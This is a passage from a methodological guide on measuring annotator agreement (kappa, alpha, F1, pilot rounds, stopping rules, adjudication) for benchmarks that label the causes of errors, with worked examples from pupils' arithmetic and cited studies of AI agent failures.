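The low kappa on the worksheet is therefore less paradoxical than it looks. Category-specific agreement on "other" is only 33%, and ten answers received that label from either teacher. Moons and Vandervieren quote a reply to Gwet in which Kraemer and colleagues say that high reliability is difficult to achieve with any measure when the cases are nearly all alike. The worksheet shows that the teachers recognise ordinary calculation errors, but it provides little evidence about anything else.

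Including more items from the rarer categories in the agreement study is a better remedy than changing the coefficient. A model's draft labels can help find these items, as long as the annotators don't see the drafts. Adding them also changes kappa, so the builder has to say how the items were chosen and shouldn't present the result as the agreement to expect on the whole collection.

Anyone who reports AC1 should also report kappa. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, two clinicians' judgements about schizoid personality disorder gave a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. The study interprets both on the same scale, as "moderate" and "substantial" agreement respectively. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the same scale for both coefficients because they are not comparable.

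### Several causes for one item

A pupil may copy a number wrongly and also add wrongly. If annotators can record both causes, ordinary kappa is unsuitable because it assumes one label per item. Treating each combination as its own category would count a partial match as a complete disagreement, and six causes would produce 63 non-empty combinations.

For *SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles such as mentally folding a cube, two of the authors independently labelled 100 failures by multimodal models. They answered a separate yes-or-no question for each error category, and the team calculated Cohen's kappa for each one.

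| Type of error | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0.90 |
| Spatial transformation | 0.81 |
| Method | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.96 |
| Spatial memory | 0.89 |
| Calculation and reasoning | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.88 |

These figures are high, but both annotators were authors, who may share unwritten rules. The perfect score may also be based on only a few cases, since calculation and reasoning errors were rare in the benchmark's wider error analysis.

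Averaging kappa across categories gives rare and common categories equal weight. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had two language models label failures in 10,000 chatbot conversations, using eight categories that could overlap. Overall kappa was 0.81, but the average across categories was 0.60. For "the drift", in which a conversation moves away from what the user wanted, the models agreed on 94% of conversations but kappa was 0.32. Most of that agreement must have come from conversations to which neither model applied the label.

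The average kappa includes a ninth label that is not among the eight defined categories. Agreement on this label rounds to 100%, but its kappa is 0. Without it, the average would rise to 0.67. If neither annotator ever uses a category, its kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

Moons and Vandervieren avoid both problems by pooling. They subtract chance agreement from observed agreement for each category, add up the differences, and divide by the sum of the largest differences possible:

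κ = Σ(P_o,c − P_e,c) / Σ(1 − P_e,c)

Unused categories add nothing to either sum. We can check the method on teachers A and B by treating each of the three categories as a yes-or-no question about each answer. The separate kappas are 0.78 for calculation, 0.38 for comprehension and 0.37 for concept. They average 0.51, but pooling gives 0.55, the same as the original kappa. Moons and Vandervieren prove that their coefficient reduces to Fleiss' kappa when each item has exactly one label and all categories count equally.

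Putting every yes-or-no decision into a single table differs from pooling. For the two teachers, the single table would give a kappa of 0.655, because they would get credit for both knowing that calculation errors are common. A paper that reports an "overall" kappa for several labels should therefore say how it combined them.

All these yes-or-no methods count two annotators as agreeing when both leave a category out. A stricter alternative divides the number of causes both chose by the number at least one of them chose. If one teacher selects comprehension and transcription and the other selects only comprehension, they score 1/2. This measure is undefined when neither selects anything. Krippendorff has also extended alpha to items with several labels, in *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data*, and the Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*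 page offers software for it.

Potts and Sudhof's study also shows how much agreement depends on what annotators see. The two models' overall kappa for these categories was 0.52 when they read the full conversations and 0.81 when they read only a short report of warning signs that they and a third model had tagged earlier. The higher figure shows that the models drew similar conclusions from the same report, and any mistake in that report would have carried over into both models' labels.

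### Subcategories and marked passages

Some category sets divide broad causes into narrower ones. Suppose "knowledge error" divides into "false formula" and "missing definition". If one annotator chooses "knowledge error: false formula" and another chooses "comprehension", they disagree about the broad cause. It would be unfair to also count a disagreement about the type of knowledge error, since the second annotator never had to choose one.

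Annotators can sometimes choose a subcategory only after choosing another item, so Moons and Vandervieren compare only the annotators who could have chosen it. They weight each subcategory by how often it was available, so that one available only twice can't greatly lower the overall result. In the geometry example, where teachers could tick some items only after ticking others, the agreement coefficient was 0.692.

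A simpler approach is to report one kappa for the broad categories and another for the subcategories, the second calculated only on items where the annotators agreed on the broad category. If comprehension and concept errors were treated as two kinds of "understanding error", teachers A and B would have a kappa of 0.78 for the broad categories and 0.13 for the subcategories, a difference that a single figure would hide.

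Annotators may also have to mark where an error occurs, such as a line of working or a range of steps in an agent's transcript. Calculating kappa for each step works poorly, because most steps in a long transcript contain no error and the annotators will agree about nearly all of them. James describes the usual alternative, which is to treat one annotator's marked passages as the answer key and calculate F1 for the other's. If annotator A marks five passages, annotator B marks four, and three match exactly, F1 is 2 × 3 / (5 + 4) = 0.67.

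If annotator A marks steps 12 to 15 and annotator B marks steps 12 to 14, they have probably found the same failure, but an exact-match test counts this as no agreement. Builders can add a second F1 that counts overlapping passages as matches, provided they state how much overlap is enough. A coefficient called gamma automatically finds the best pairing of the annotators' passages, penalises differences in position and category, and corrects for chance. James warns that gamma is demanding to compute and hard to interpret.

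For most error-cause benchmarks, it is clearer to report F1 for the error's location and then kappa for its cause, with kappa calculated only on passages that both annotators marked. Papers also need to report the number of unmatched passages, because two annotators who find mostly different errors can still have a high kappa on the few they share.

### What to report

A coefficient from 100 items is only an estimate. For the two teachers, a standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.69. A builder can also get an interval by bootstrapping, or drawing 100 items at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculating kappa. Moons and Vandervieren advise doing this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) does this for alpha, even when labels are missing.

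Figures for rare categories are much less certain. Agreement on concept errors was 47%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. These intervals also apply only to A and B labeling similar answers, and two other teachers might agree much less.

| What to report | Example for the 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Coefficient, with any weights or method of combining categories | Cohen's kappa, unweighted: 0.55 |
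| Observed and chance agreement | 77% and 48.5% |
| Number of items and how the builder chose them | 100, drawn at random from the collection |
| Number of annotators and their background | Two mathematics teachers who did not help design the categories |
| Interval | 95% interval: 0.42 to 0.69 |
| Agreement by category | Calculation 92%, comprehension 50%, concept 47% |
| Missing labels | None |
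| What annotators saw | The question, the answer and the pupil's working, but no model drafts |
| When the builder compared the labels | Before the teachers discussed any of the answers |

Whether agreement is measured before or after annotators discuss their labels can change the result more than the choice of coefficient. If the teachers discussed their 23 disagreements and settled 18, they would agree on 95% of the answers. That figure would measure how well they can compromise, but a third teacher working only from the guideline might still disagree with them about a quarter of the time. Builders can also publish the post-discussion figure if they label it clearly.

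Publishing the full table of counts also helps, and publishing each annotator's original labels is better still. Wang and colleagues give an average kappa of 0.88 in their appendix but a single kappa of 0.85 in the main text, apparently for the same 100 failures. With the original labels, a reader could find the source of the difference and calculate any other coefficient.

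## Running pilot rounds and deciding when to stop

Teachers A and B had a kappa of 0.55. To find out which sentence of the guideline needs rewriting, the builder has to look at the answers they labelled differently, because kappa doesn't show this. A pilot round produces such disagreements with little work, before anyone labels the full collection.

### One round, step by step

1. Draw a varied batch. Take most items at random, then add some that a model's draft labels place in rare categories. Don't show the annotators the drafts.
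2. Have every annotator label the whole batch separately and write one line of evidence for each label.
3. Calculate agreement before anyone discusses an item, both overall and for each category. Leave the added items out of the overall figure.
4. List the disagreements by pair of categories.
5. Sort them by their reason: a slip, an unclear rule, a missing category or insufficient evidence.
6. Revise the guideline.
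7. Relabel the items from earlier rounds under the revised guideline.
8. Draw a fresh batch and start again.

About 60 random items are enough for a first round. If a problem affects one item in 20, a batch of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example, compared with 79% for a batch of 30.

Suppose two teachers label 60 wrong answers and disagree on 18. The invented results below show what the fourth and fifth steps might produce.

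| Categories the teachers chose | Disagreements | What they found on looking again |
|---|---|---|
| Problem comprehension and conceptual knowledge | 8 | In five, the page shows only 6 × 4 = 24. In three, one teacher overlooked the words "area =" |
| Calculation and attention | 5 | The pupil wrote a false line such as 7 × 8 = 54, and the guideline has no rule for this |
| Calculation and transcription | 3 | One teacher misread a digit |
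| Procedural and conceptual knowledge | 2 | The mathematics is right, but the answer is in a form the question didn't allow |

Asking both teachers to point to their evidence usually reveals why they disagreed. If one of them says "I missed that", it was a slip. If they point to the same line of working but draw different conclusions from it, the rule is unclear. If both say they chose the least bad label, a category may be missing. If neither can point to anything on the page that favours one cause, the evidence is insufficient.

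Each reason calls for a different response. The five disagreements about 7 × 8 = 54 need a boundary rule. In the five about 6 × 4 = 24, the teachers should have chosen "cannot be determined", because no rule can supply evidence that the pupil left out. The two answers in the wrong form may justify a new category if more turn up. Slips need no change to the guideline unless they recur. If teachers keep overlooking "area =", the photograph may be too small on the annotation form.

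Teachers may be inclined to call every disagreement a slip, because then nobody has to rewrite the guidelines. A junior teacher may also defer to a senior one and call their own reasonable reading a mistake. The written evidence from the second step helps because it shows what each teacher saw before hearing the other's view.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends a similar cycle when a model does the labelling. It advises researchers to inspect the disagreements, clarify definitions, add borderline examples and run the annotation again. It also warns that poor agreement with the reference labels may mean those labels are inconsistent. Builders should therefore look at a few items the teachers agreed on, in case they agreed for different reasons.

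Measuring agreement separately for each category can show which rule is faulty. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of failures in multi-agent AI systems, three people independently labelled 536 cases. Fleiss' kappa was 0.81 for the type of step that had failed, but only 0.37 for one of the four failure categories. That category also accounted for 86 of the 123 category labels added in the final annotation. The annotators had trouble deciding when an agent was repeating itself or no longer making progress, so the researchers wrote an explicit rule for it. These agreement figures come from the initial labels for all 536 cases, and a pilot might have exposed the problem after a few dozen.

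Relabelling the earlier items shows whether a new rule has unwanted effects. Suppose the team adds the rule "if a line of arithmetic is false, choose calculation". This rule settles the five disagreements, but it might also change the label on an answer that both teachers had called a transcription error, where a pupil copied 35 as 53 and then wrote 53 + 10 = 45. The teachers can then decide whether to accept that change or narrow the rule.

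### Three batches of learners' English

Coyne and colleagues describe such a pilot in unusual detail. Two annotators who had taught English labelled errors by learners at every level from beginner to highly proficient. They labelled 114 randomly chosen items, then another 114, then 228. Between batches, they discussed their disagreements and updated the guideline.

| Decision | Measure | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
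|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error tag, from a list of 81 | Exact match | 63.2% | 69.3% | 76.3% |
| Error tag, from a list of 81 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Which words to highlight | Exact match | 18.4% | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| Which words to highlight | F1 for overlapping words | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Does the error break a general rule of English? | Exact match | 70.2% | 74.6% | 80.3% |
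| Does the feedback give the correction or only a hint? | Exact match | 62.3% | 70.2% | 80.3% |

Agreement rose on every measure, and the annotators couldn't have been remembering earlier answers because each batch was new. Agreement on the error tag rose by 6 percentage points between the first two batches, but this could be due to chance, since with 114 items in each batch the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points. The 13-point rise from the first batch to the last is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of items, although the true gain could be from 3 to 24 points.

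The final alpha of 0.79 is higher than the exact-match rate of 76.3% because the two figures cover different items. Alpha leaves out items that both annotators rejected as unsuitable, while the exact-match rate includes them. If both figures covered the same items, alpha would be lower, because correcting for chance lowers any agreement short of 100%.

The largest improvement was in choosing which words to highlight, where exact agreement rose from 18.4% to 51.8% after a major rewrite of that section of the guideline. If a learner writes "We put down the fire", only "down" is wrong, so one good teacher might highlight that word and another the whole verb. Coyne and colleagues tell annotators to highlight "put down", because the feedback will discuss the two words together. Annotators can follow this rule once it is written down, but they couldn't infer it from general knowledge of English.

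This pilot can't separate the effect of better rules from the effect of practice. Both annotators were co-authors, and one was the first author, so they may also have learned each other's preferences in discussion without writing them all down. The highlighting figures give a rough idea of the rewrite's contribution. Between the first two batches, exact agreement rose by 33 points on highlighting and by 4 to 8 points on the other three decisions. If practice and discussion helped all four decisions about equally, most of the extra gain came from the rewrite. But agreement on highlighting also started much lower, so it had more room to improve.

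A better test would be to have an outsider label the same 228 items using only the final guideline. If the outsider agreed with each author on about 76% of the tags, the guideline would contain most of what the authors had learned.

### Where the usual thresholds come from

Many papers use a published scale to judge annotator agreement. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* shows the best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, alongside Altman's slightly adapted version.

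| Kappa | Landis and Koch (1977) | Altman (1991) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | No label |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good |

Landis and Koch proposed their bands while discussing how neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and they called the divisions arbitrary. They didn't base the bands on the harm a wrong diagnosis does, or on any study of how trustworthy labels at each level were.

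Krippendorff's thresholds, which come from content analysis (the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts), are stricter. He advises researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. These figures began as the reporting policy of a 1969 study of violence on television. They at least link the level of agreement to how researchers may use the data, but thresholds chosen for counting violent scenes may not suit an answer key.

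No single threshold for kappa or alpha works everywhere, because the same value can describe very different situations. Merging two categories raised the agreement rating for teachers A and B from "moderate" to "substantial", while 92% raw agreement on the worksheet of mostly calculation errors rated only "fair". A builder who has promised to reach 0.80 can often do so by simplifying the category set or choosing easier items.

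*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. For a benchmark, it depends on which comparisons between models the labels have to support. Suppose two careful teachers choose the same category for 80% of items. A model that diagnosed errors exactly as one of them does would score 80% against the other's labels. If one model scores 78% and another 84%, the labels can't show whether the higher-scoring model understands pupils or has only matched one teacher's habits. The same labels might be adequate for showing that a model scoring 30% is far behind.

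Reaching an agreement threshold doesn't make the labels correct. When a page shows only 6 × 4 = 24, the best result would be for all annotators to choose "cannot be determined".

### What 90% on 30 questions can show

Song and colleagues had ScratchMath's teachers repeat their trial labelling until agreement on a standard set of 30 questions passed 90%. They don't name the agreement measure, which could be the average over pairs of teachers or the share of questions on which everyone agreed. If five teachers label every question and agreement averages 90% over pairs, all five may agree on as few as 75% of the questions. It is also unclear whether the 90% figure covers the seven categories, the written explanations or both.

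On the simplest reading, each question counts as either an agreement or a disagreement. The teachers then need at least 28 matches out of 30 to pass 90%, since 27 would be exactly 90%. A result of 28 has a 95% interval of about 79% to 98%, so the teachers might disagree on almost no questions or on as many as one in five.

The table shows how often a team would pass by luck, assuming it gets a new random set of 30 questions for each attempt and does not improve between attempts.

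| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing one set | Chance of passing at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 80% | 4% | 20% |
| 85% | 15% | 56% |
| 90% | 41% | 93% |
| 95% | 81% | Almost 100% |

A single set of 30 is hard to pass. A team with a true rate of 80% would pass only about 4% of the time, and even a team with a true rate of 90% would usually fail. But each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck, and after five attempts the team at 80% has a 20% chance of having passed. Song and colleagues don't say how many sessions their teachers needed.

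A true rate of about 80% is quite plausible for these categories. Human experts tested on the finished benchmark chose the reference category for 78.4% of primary-school items and 81.5% of middle-school items. The experts may not have had the teachers' training, so these figures don't directly estimate how well the teachers agreed. On the other hand, the items had already passed a filter that removed errors whose category nobody could determine.

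Thirty questions also provide little evidence about rare categories. "Attention and detail" makes up 4.5% of the finished primary-school items. If the researchers had drawn the standard set at random from the same mix, there would be a one-in-four chance that it contained no such error. They may have chosen the questions to cover every category, which would be sensible for training, but then the 90% wouldn't apply to the collection as a whole.

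### Reused items and fresh items

The calculation above is generous to ScratchMath's rule, because the teachers labelled the same 30 questions each time and discussed the doubtful ones in between. Suppose they agree on 24 questions in the first session and then discuss the other six. If they remember what they decided about four of these, they will agree on 28 next time and pass, even if the guideline hasn't changed. They may disagree again when the same problem appears in the full collection with different numbers.

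Reusing items across rounds is common and useful. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven annotators judged chatbots' responses on 20 attributes, held a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then did a second round, apparently on the same responses. Three experts also labelled these responses, so the researchers could calculate how much closer each annotator had come to the experts. When both rounds use the same items, a difference in difficulty can't explain the change, and researchers can see which annotators still need help. But an annotator who remembers the workshop will improve even if they couldn't apply the same reasoning to a new case.

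New items avoid that problem, but they may differ in difficulty from the earlier ones. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study that traces language models' failures back to parts of their input, two annotators sorted the failures by pattern, discussed their category definitions, and then measured agreement again. On failures from EvalPlus, a programming test, agreement was 58.3% before the discussion and 83.3% after it. The first figure comes from 12 cases and the second from 24, so at least half of the later cases were new. The 95% intervals, 32% to 81% and 64% to 93%, overlap considerably, and the apparent gain could partly reflect an easier set of cases.

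On a related decision, agreement rose from 47.4% of 19 cases before the discussion to 88.2% of 34 cases after it, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The study reports agreement after the discussion only for EvalPlus, so the published figures don't show whether the discussion helped with failures to follow instructions, where the annotators had agreed on the pattern in 38.9% of cases.

Builders need both reused and fresh items in pilot rounds. Relabeling items from earlier rounds shows whether a revised rule settles the disagreements that prompted it. The decision to stop should depend on agreement on fresh items, because only those can show whether annotators will agree on the rest of the collection.

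### Why 0.85 isn't necessarily better than 0.65

Two 2026 studies of AI agents show how much agreement scores depend on who labels which items. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reports a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds. Three experts separately labelled a sample of 50 records using the full list of failure patterns, which had 45 entries in its final version. Between rounds, they added, merged and clarified categories until they reached a consensus. The paper mentions only this sample, so the experts apparently relabelled the same 50 records each round. By the fifth round, they would have known these records well, and they had rewritten the categories to fit them.

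The paper calls the coefficient Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators, but doesn't explain how it combines three. It also gives no separate figures for each group of patterns. The researchers say experts can judge failures that leave a trace in a file, such as code that contradicts the final report, more reliably than failures in the quality of the agent's reasoning. They are less confident in their results for the reasoning failures. Some patterns are too rare to test on 50 records. An automated annotator found that an agent had spent its effort on low-value sources in only 9 of the 800 runs, so a random sample of 50 would contain fewer than one such run on average.

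Li and colleagues started with a much lower kappa, about 0.3 to 0.4 in their pilot, mainly because of ambiguous boundary cases and inconsistent readings of the finer categories. They revised the definitions, the boundary rules and the templates for extracting evidence, then froze the procedure before labelling the full collection.

They later calibrated a second annotator on a separate set of items. This annotator labelled 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from research papers without seeing the existing labels or any model's suggestions. The table shows the kappa between the two annotators' labels.

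| Decision | GitHub failures | Failures from papers |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was responsible | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of the work | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Ability involved | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type of failure, from a list of 65 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

A kappa of 0.65 on unfamiliar cases is better evidence for a guideline than 0.85 on the records used to write it. The 0.65 from Li and colleagues comes from someone who had to apply a frozen guideline to unfamiliar cases, which is much closer to what a new annotator would have to do. The 0.85 in the first study comes from people who had helped to shape the categories and were probably labelling familiar records. The two tasks also differ in difficulty and in how much agreement to expect by chance, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the first study has clearer categories. Its experts decided which of 45 patterns occurred in a long record, whereas Li and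 colleagues' annotators chose one of 65 types for a single failure that somebody had already isolated.

We also can't treat the rise from 0.3–0.4 to 0.61–0.79 as the effect of the revision, because the items changed and the annotators probably did too. The paper doesn't report the number of pilot cases or separate pilot figures for the four decisions. A clean comparison would need two equally experienced newcomers to label the same unseen failures, one using the old guideline and the other using the new one.

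Li and colleagues also report that, over the whole GitHub collection, the original annotator and a language model reached a kappa of 0.81 on the name of the failure, well above the 0.65 between the two people on the type. Some of the candidate labels proposed during annotation had come from a model. If the original annotator saw some of these, anchoring may have raised the agreement. The second person's blind check was worth the effort because, without it, the 0.81 would have looked like the best available estimate.

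After freezing the list of categories, they also tested it on 69 failures that they then collected from 12 more recent studies. All but one, a "context collapse", fitted an existing type. This test is separate from agreement, because annotators can agree perfectly on labels from a list that lacks an important cause, and a case can fit the list even when two annotators would choose different types for it.

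### When agreement stops rising

In some pilots, the annotators have settled every label boundary they can think of, but each new batch still produces the same disagreements. Another round of discussion may then do little except teach them to make the same guesses.

One response to low agreement in a pilot is to change the annotators. *How2Everything* (2026) had people judge whether step-by-step instructions contained a critical failure, such as telling the reader to cut a board into five equal pieces and later to put the largest one on top. The pilot's alpha was only 0.273. For the final round, the researchers used a short qualification test to choose the three annotators who best understood the task. This is a reasonable way to get better labels, but any improvement came at least partly from selecting people, so someone who reuses the guideline with unselected annotators shouldn't expect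 the same agreement.

Another option is to ask annotators an easier question. Even the three selected annotators reached an alpha of only 0.307 when locating the first failure, so the researchers used only their judgements of whether a critical failure was present at all. Builders of error-cause benchmarks can similarly merge two categories that annotators confuse. If they need to keep the distinction, they can collect more evidence about each error, perhaps including the pupil's other answers. A pilot is useful even if it only shows that teachers can't tell two causes apart using a single page, because the builders learn this before paying for thousands of labels.

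### A stopping rule based on unseen items

The builder should write the stopping rule before the first round, when nobody yet knows which version would be convenient. A rule for schoolwork could look like this:

1. Choose the agreement measure, the lowest acceptable level of agreement and the maximum number of final tests.
2. Set aside a random test set that no annotator or guideline writer opens.
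3. Run pilot rounds on other items until two fresh batches in a row produce no new category or boundary rule.
4. Freeze the guideline, including its examples and the annotation form.
5. Have annotators label the test set separately. At least one of them should have taken no part in the pilot and should have trained on different items.
6. Start formal labelling only if the lower end of the 95% interval for agreement is above the level chosen in the first step.
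7. If the test fails, discuss its items, revise the guideline and use a new test set next time.

Freezing the guideline before the test matters because later changes make the result harder to interpret. ScratchMath's team held two meetings after the trials to settle the final procedure, and any rule they changed then would have gone into formal labelling without the 90% check.

With a minimum of 80% and a test set of 150 items, two annotators would need to agree on at least 130 items (86.7%) to pass. If their true rate of agreement were 80%, they would pass about 2% of the time. If it were 90%, they would pass about 93% of the time, compared with 41% under the 30-question rule. The larger test is therefore less likely to fail a good team, and it is also harder to pass by luck. If the team were limited to two attempts, its chance of passing with a true rate of 80% would stay below 5%.

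Percentage agreement keeps this arithmetic simple, but it isn't enough when one category dominates. The builder can apply the same rule to kappa, with a bootstrapped interval, and should test the most difficult boundary separately, for example by adding 40 items that seem to lie between problem comprehension and conceptual knowledge. If the teachers agree on 30 of them, the interval is about 60% to 86%. That is above the 50% they would reach by picking one of the two categories at random, but at the lower end they would still disagree on 40% of such items. The builder has to decide in advance whether such a result is good enough to keep the categories separate.

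A collection the size of ScratchMath's has enough items for both piloting and testing. Three pilot batches of 60 and two test sets of 150 would have used 480 of its 3,400 questions, or about 14%. The teachers had to label those questions anyway. If the team passes a test, it can add the labels from that test directly to the benchmark, because they follow the final guideline.

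## Labelling the full set and settling disagreements

Once the guideline has passed its test, the builder has to decide how many people will label each remaining item, who will label which items, and how to settle disagreements. Like the stopping rule, these decisions should be written down before this labelling starts.

### How many people should label each item

Suppose a builder has 3,400 items, as Song and colleagues did, and each annotator chooses the right cause 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, any two annotators will disagree on about a third of the items.

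| Plan | Labels needed | Final labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 3,400 | 80% |
| One label per item, and a second on a random 15% | 3,910 | About 80% |
| Two labels per item, and a third where they differ | About 7,900 | About 90% |
| Three labels per item | 10,200 | About 90% |

The last two plans give the same majority labels, because a third label can't change the majority when the first two agree. Labelling everything three times makes sense only if the builder wants to know how opinion divides on every item. A second label on a random 15% of items is enough to estimate agreement, and may be sufficient for a study of why agents fail. But a benchmark that scores models against each label should have at least two labels per item.

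These figures overstate the labels' accuracy because teachers trained together make some of the same mistakes, and nobody asks for a third opinion when two teachers choose the same wrong cause.

The builder should assign items at random and vary which annotators are paired. If one teacher labels all the grade 3 work and another all the grade 5 work, any difference between the grades may come from the teachers. Five annotators form ten pairs, so 500 items with two labels each would give 50 items per pair, enough to notice an annotator who disagrees with everybody else. If only some teachers know the middle-school curriculum, the builder can randomise within each school level. Annotators should also see items in random order, which makes changes in an annotator's standard easier to detect.

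### More items or more labels per item

With a fixed budget, collecting more labels per item means labelling fewer items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off with a simulator fitted to five sets of human judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is safe. Simulated annotators gave each item several labels, and two simulated models answered each item the same number of times. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the annotators, and model B's answers had extra noise. A good test should therefore rank A above B.

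One measure, accuracy, was how often a model's most frequent answer matched the annotators' most frequent label. With 2,500 labels in total on data resembling the toxicity judgements, model A scored higher than model B in 86% of simulations when each of 2,500 items had one label. That fell to 70% with five labels on each of 500 items, and to 41% with 100 labels on each of 25 items. Taking the most frequent of many answers hides much of model B's noise, and chance also affects a test more when it has few items.

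The result reverses when a measure compares the full spread of a model's answers with that of human labels. With such a measure, the best number of labels per item was at least 40 on all five datasets, and total budgets of 250 to 1,000 labels were enough. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty therefore advise using more items to test whether a model matches the majority, and often more than ten people per item to capture the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also reports cases where 100 labels per item gave more reproducible comparisons than fewer labels on more items.

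Most error-cause benchmarks score models on matching a single category, which favours labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. But the number of categories also matters. For each measure, the table shows the smallest budget that reliably separated the two models in simulations where one category was more common than the rest, and the number of labels per item that worked best at that budget.

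| Categories | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: labels per item | Full spread: total labels | Full spread: labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4 | 500 | 120 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 100 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 80 | 250 | 240 |

The table is a poor reason to have ten teachers label every page, although read literally it suggests that a benchmark with seven categories needs more than ten labels per item. In the same simulations, one label per item gave the narrowest confidence interval for accuracy with 3, 4, 5 and 12 categories, so the two criteria conflict. The models also answered as many times as the annotators did, whereas most benchmarks score a model on one answer. Pandita and colleagues say they haven't tested the results on newly collected data.

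The simulations also treat the annotators' spread of opinion as the truth, but a pupil's error has a cause that annotators can get wrong. Suppose a builder can afford 3,000 labels and each annotator is right 80% of the time. One label on each of 3,000 items gives a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points for a model that scores 60%. Two labels per item, and a third where they differ, would cover only about 1,290 items and widen the margin to 2.7 points. However, a model that diagnosed every error correctly would score about 80% on the larger set and 90% on the smaller one. For most error-cause benchmarks, the more accurate labels are worth the wider margin.

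Each additional label on an item helps less. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, used the other annotators' labels to predict how a held-out annotator would label the emotion in a line of dialogue. On one dataset, the first label reduced a standard penalty for poor forecasts by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. On two other datasets, the second label also helped about a third as much as the first. Labelling emotions is more subjective than labelling arithmetic errors, so the exact ratio may not carry over, but the drop supports saving the third label for items where the first two differ.

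### Settling one item in different ways

Suppose three teachers label a pupil's answer of 24 for the perimeter of the 6-by-4 rectangle. The page shows 6 × 4 = 24 and a smudged word beside it. Teacher A reads the word as "area" and chooses problem comprehension. Teacher B overlooks the word and chooses conceptual knowledge because the pupil multiplied the sides. Teacher C can't read it and chooses "cannot be determined".

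**Majority vote.** Each label has one vote, so there is no majority. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) describes a procedure that breaks ties alphabetically, which here would select "cannot be determined". Renaming a category could change the result, so sending ties to a person is better. Another option is to weight votes by the annotators' stated confidence, as in *SCRum-9* (2025), a collection of social media posts about rumours. If A reports a confidence of 0.9, B 0.5 and C 0.6, A's label, problem comprehension, wins. Weighting helps only if more confident annotators are right more often.

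**Discussion.** Teacher A points to the smudge, and the others enlarge the photograph and agree that the word is "area". Under the guideline's boundary rule, the label is problem comprehension. Discussion is slow, and the most senior or stubborn teacher may prevail, but it can reveal evidence that two of the three missed. One of them should write down the deciding evidence so a later reader can check it.

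A **senior adjudicator**, who is an experienced teacher, can examine the page and the three lines of evidence, without the annotators' names, and choose a label. This is quicker than a discussion, but one person's habits determine the labels for all the hardest items. The adjudicator should choose a label before seeing the annotators' labels, and a second adjudicator should separately label a sample of the same items.

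**A statistical model.** Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 that estimates how each annotator tends to err. *CrowdAgent* (2025) explains that every annotator gets a table with the probability of each label they might give for each true category. To judge an item, we multiply each category's overall share by the probabilities of the labels the annotators gave, then scale the results so that they add up to 100%. With invented rates for the three teachers, the calculation is:

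| Correct label | Share of items | A says comprehension | B says concept | C says "cannot be determined" | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem comprehension | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0080 | 18% |
| Conceptual knowledge | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0192 | 42% |
| Cannot be determined | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0180 | 40% |

The model assigns the label "conceptual knowledge", mainly because A often uses "problem comprehension" for other errors and B rarely labels a comprehension error as conceptual. A was right this time, but the model is given only the labels, not the page. Its top two probabilities, 42% and 40%, are close enough that the item needs another look.

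### When Dawid and Skene's method helps

A builder can count annotators' error rates directly on items with known answers, as *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) explains. Dawid and Skene's method estimates these rates without known answers. It usually starts by treating the majority labels as correct and counting each annotator's errors against them. It then uses the error rates to recalculate the probable label of every item, counts the errors again, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

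*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the method on simulated votes, with three, five or seven per item. Its accuracy in recovering the true label was six to seven percentage points higher than majority vote's when some annotators were adversarial, and 3.0 to 3.5 points higher when none were. The gap grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed members of a category more often than they wrongly included other items. The simulated annotators made their mistakes independently, as the method assumes, so its advantage would probably be smaller with real annotators. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd* cites earlier studies in which majority vote did better than more complex models with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators, because those models fitted noise.

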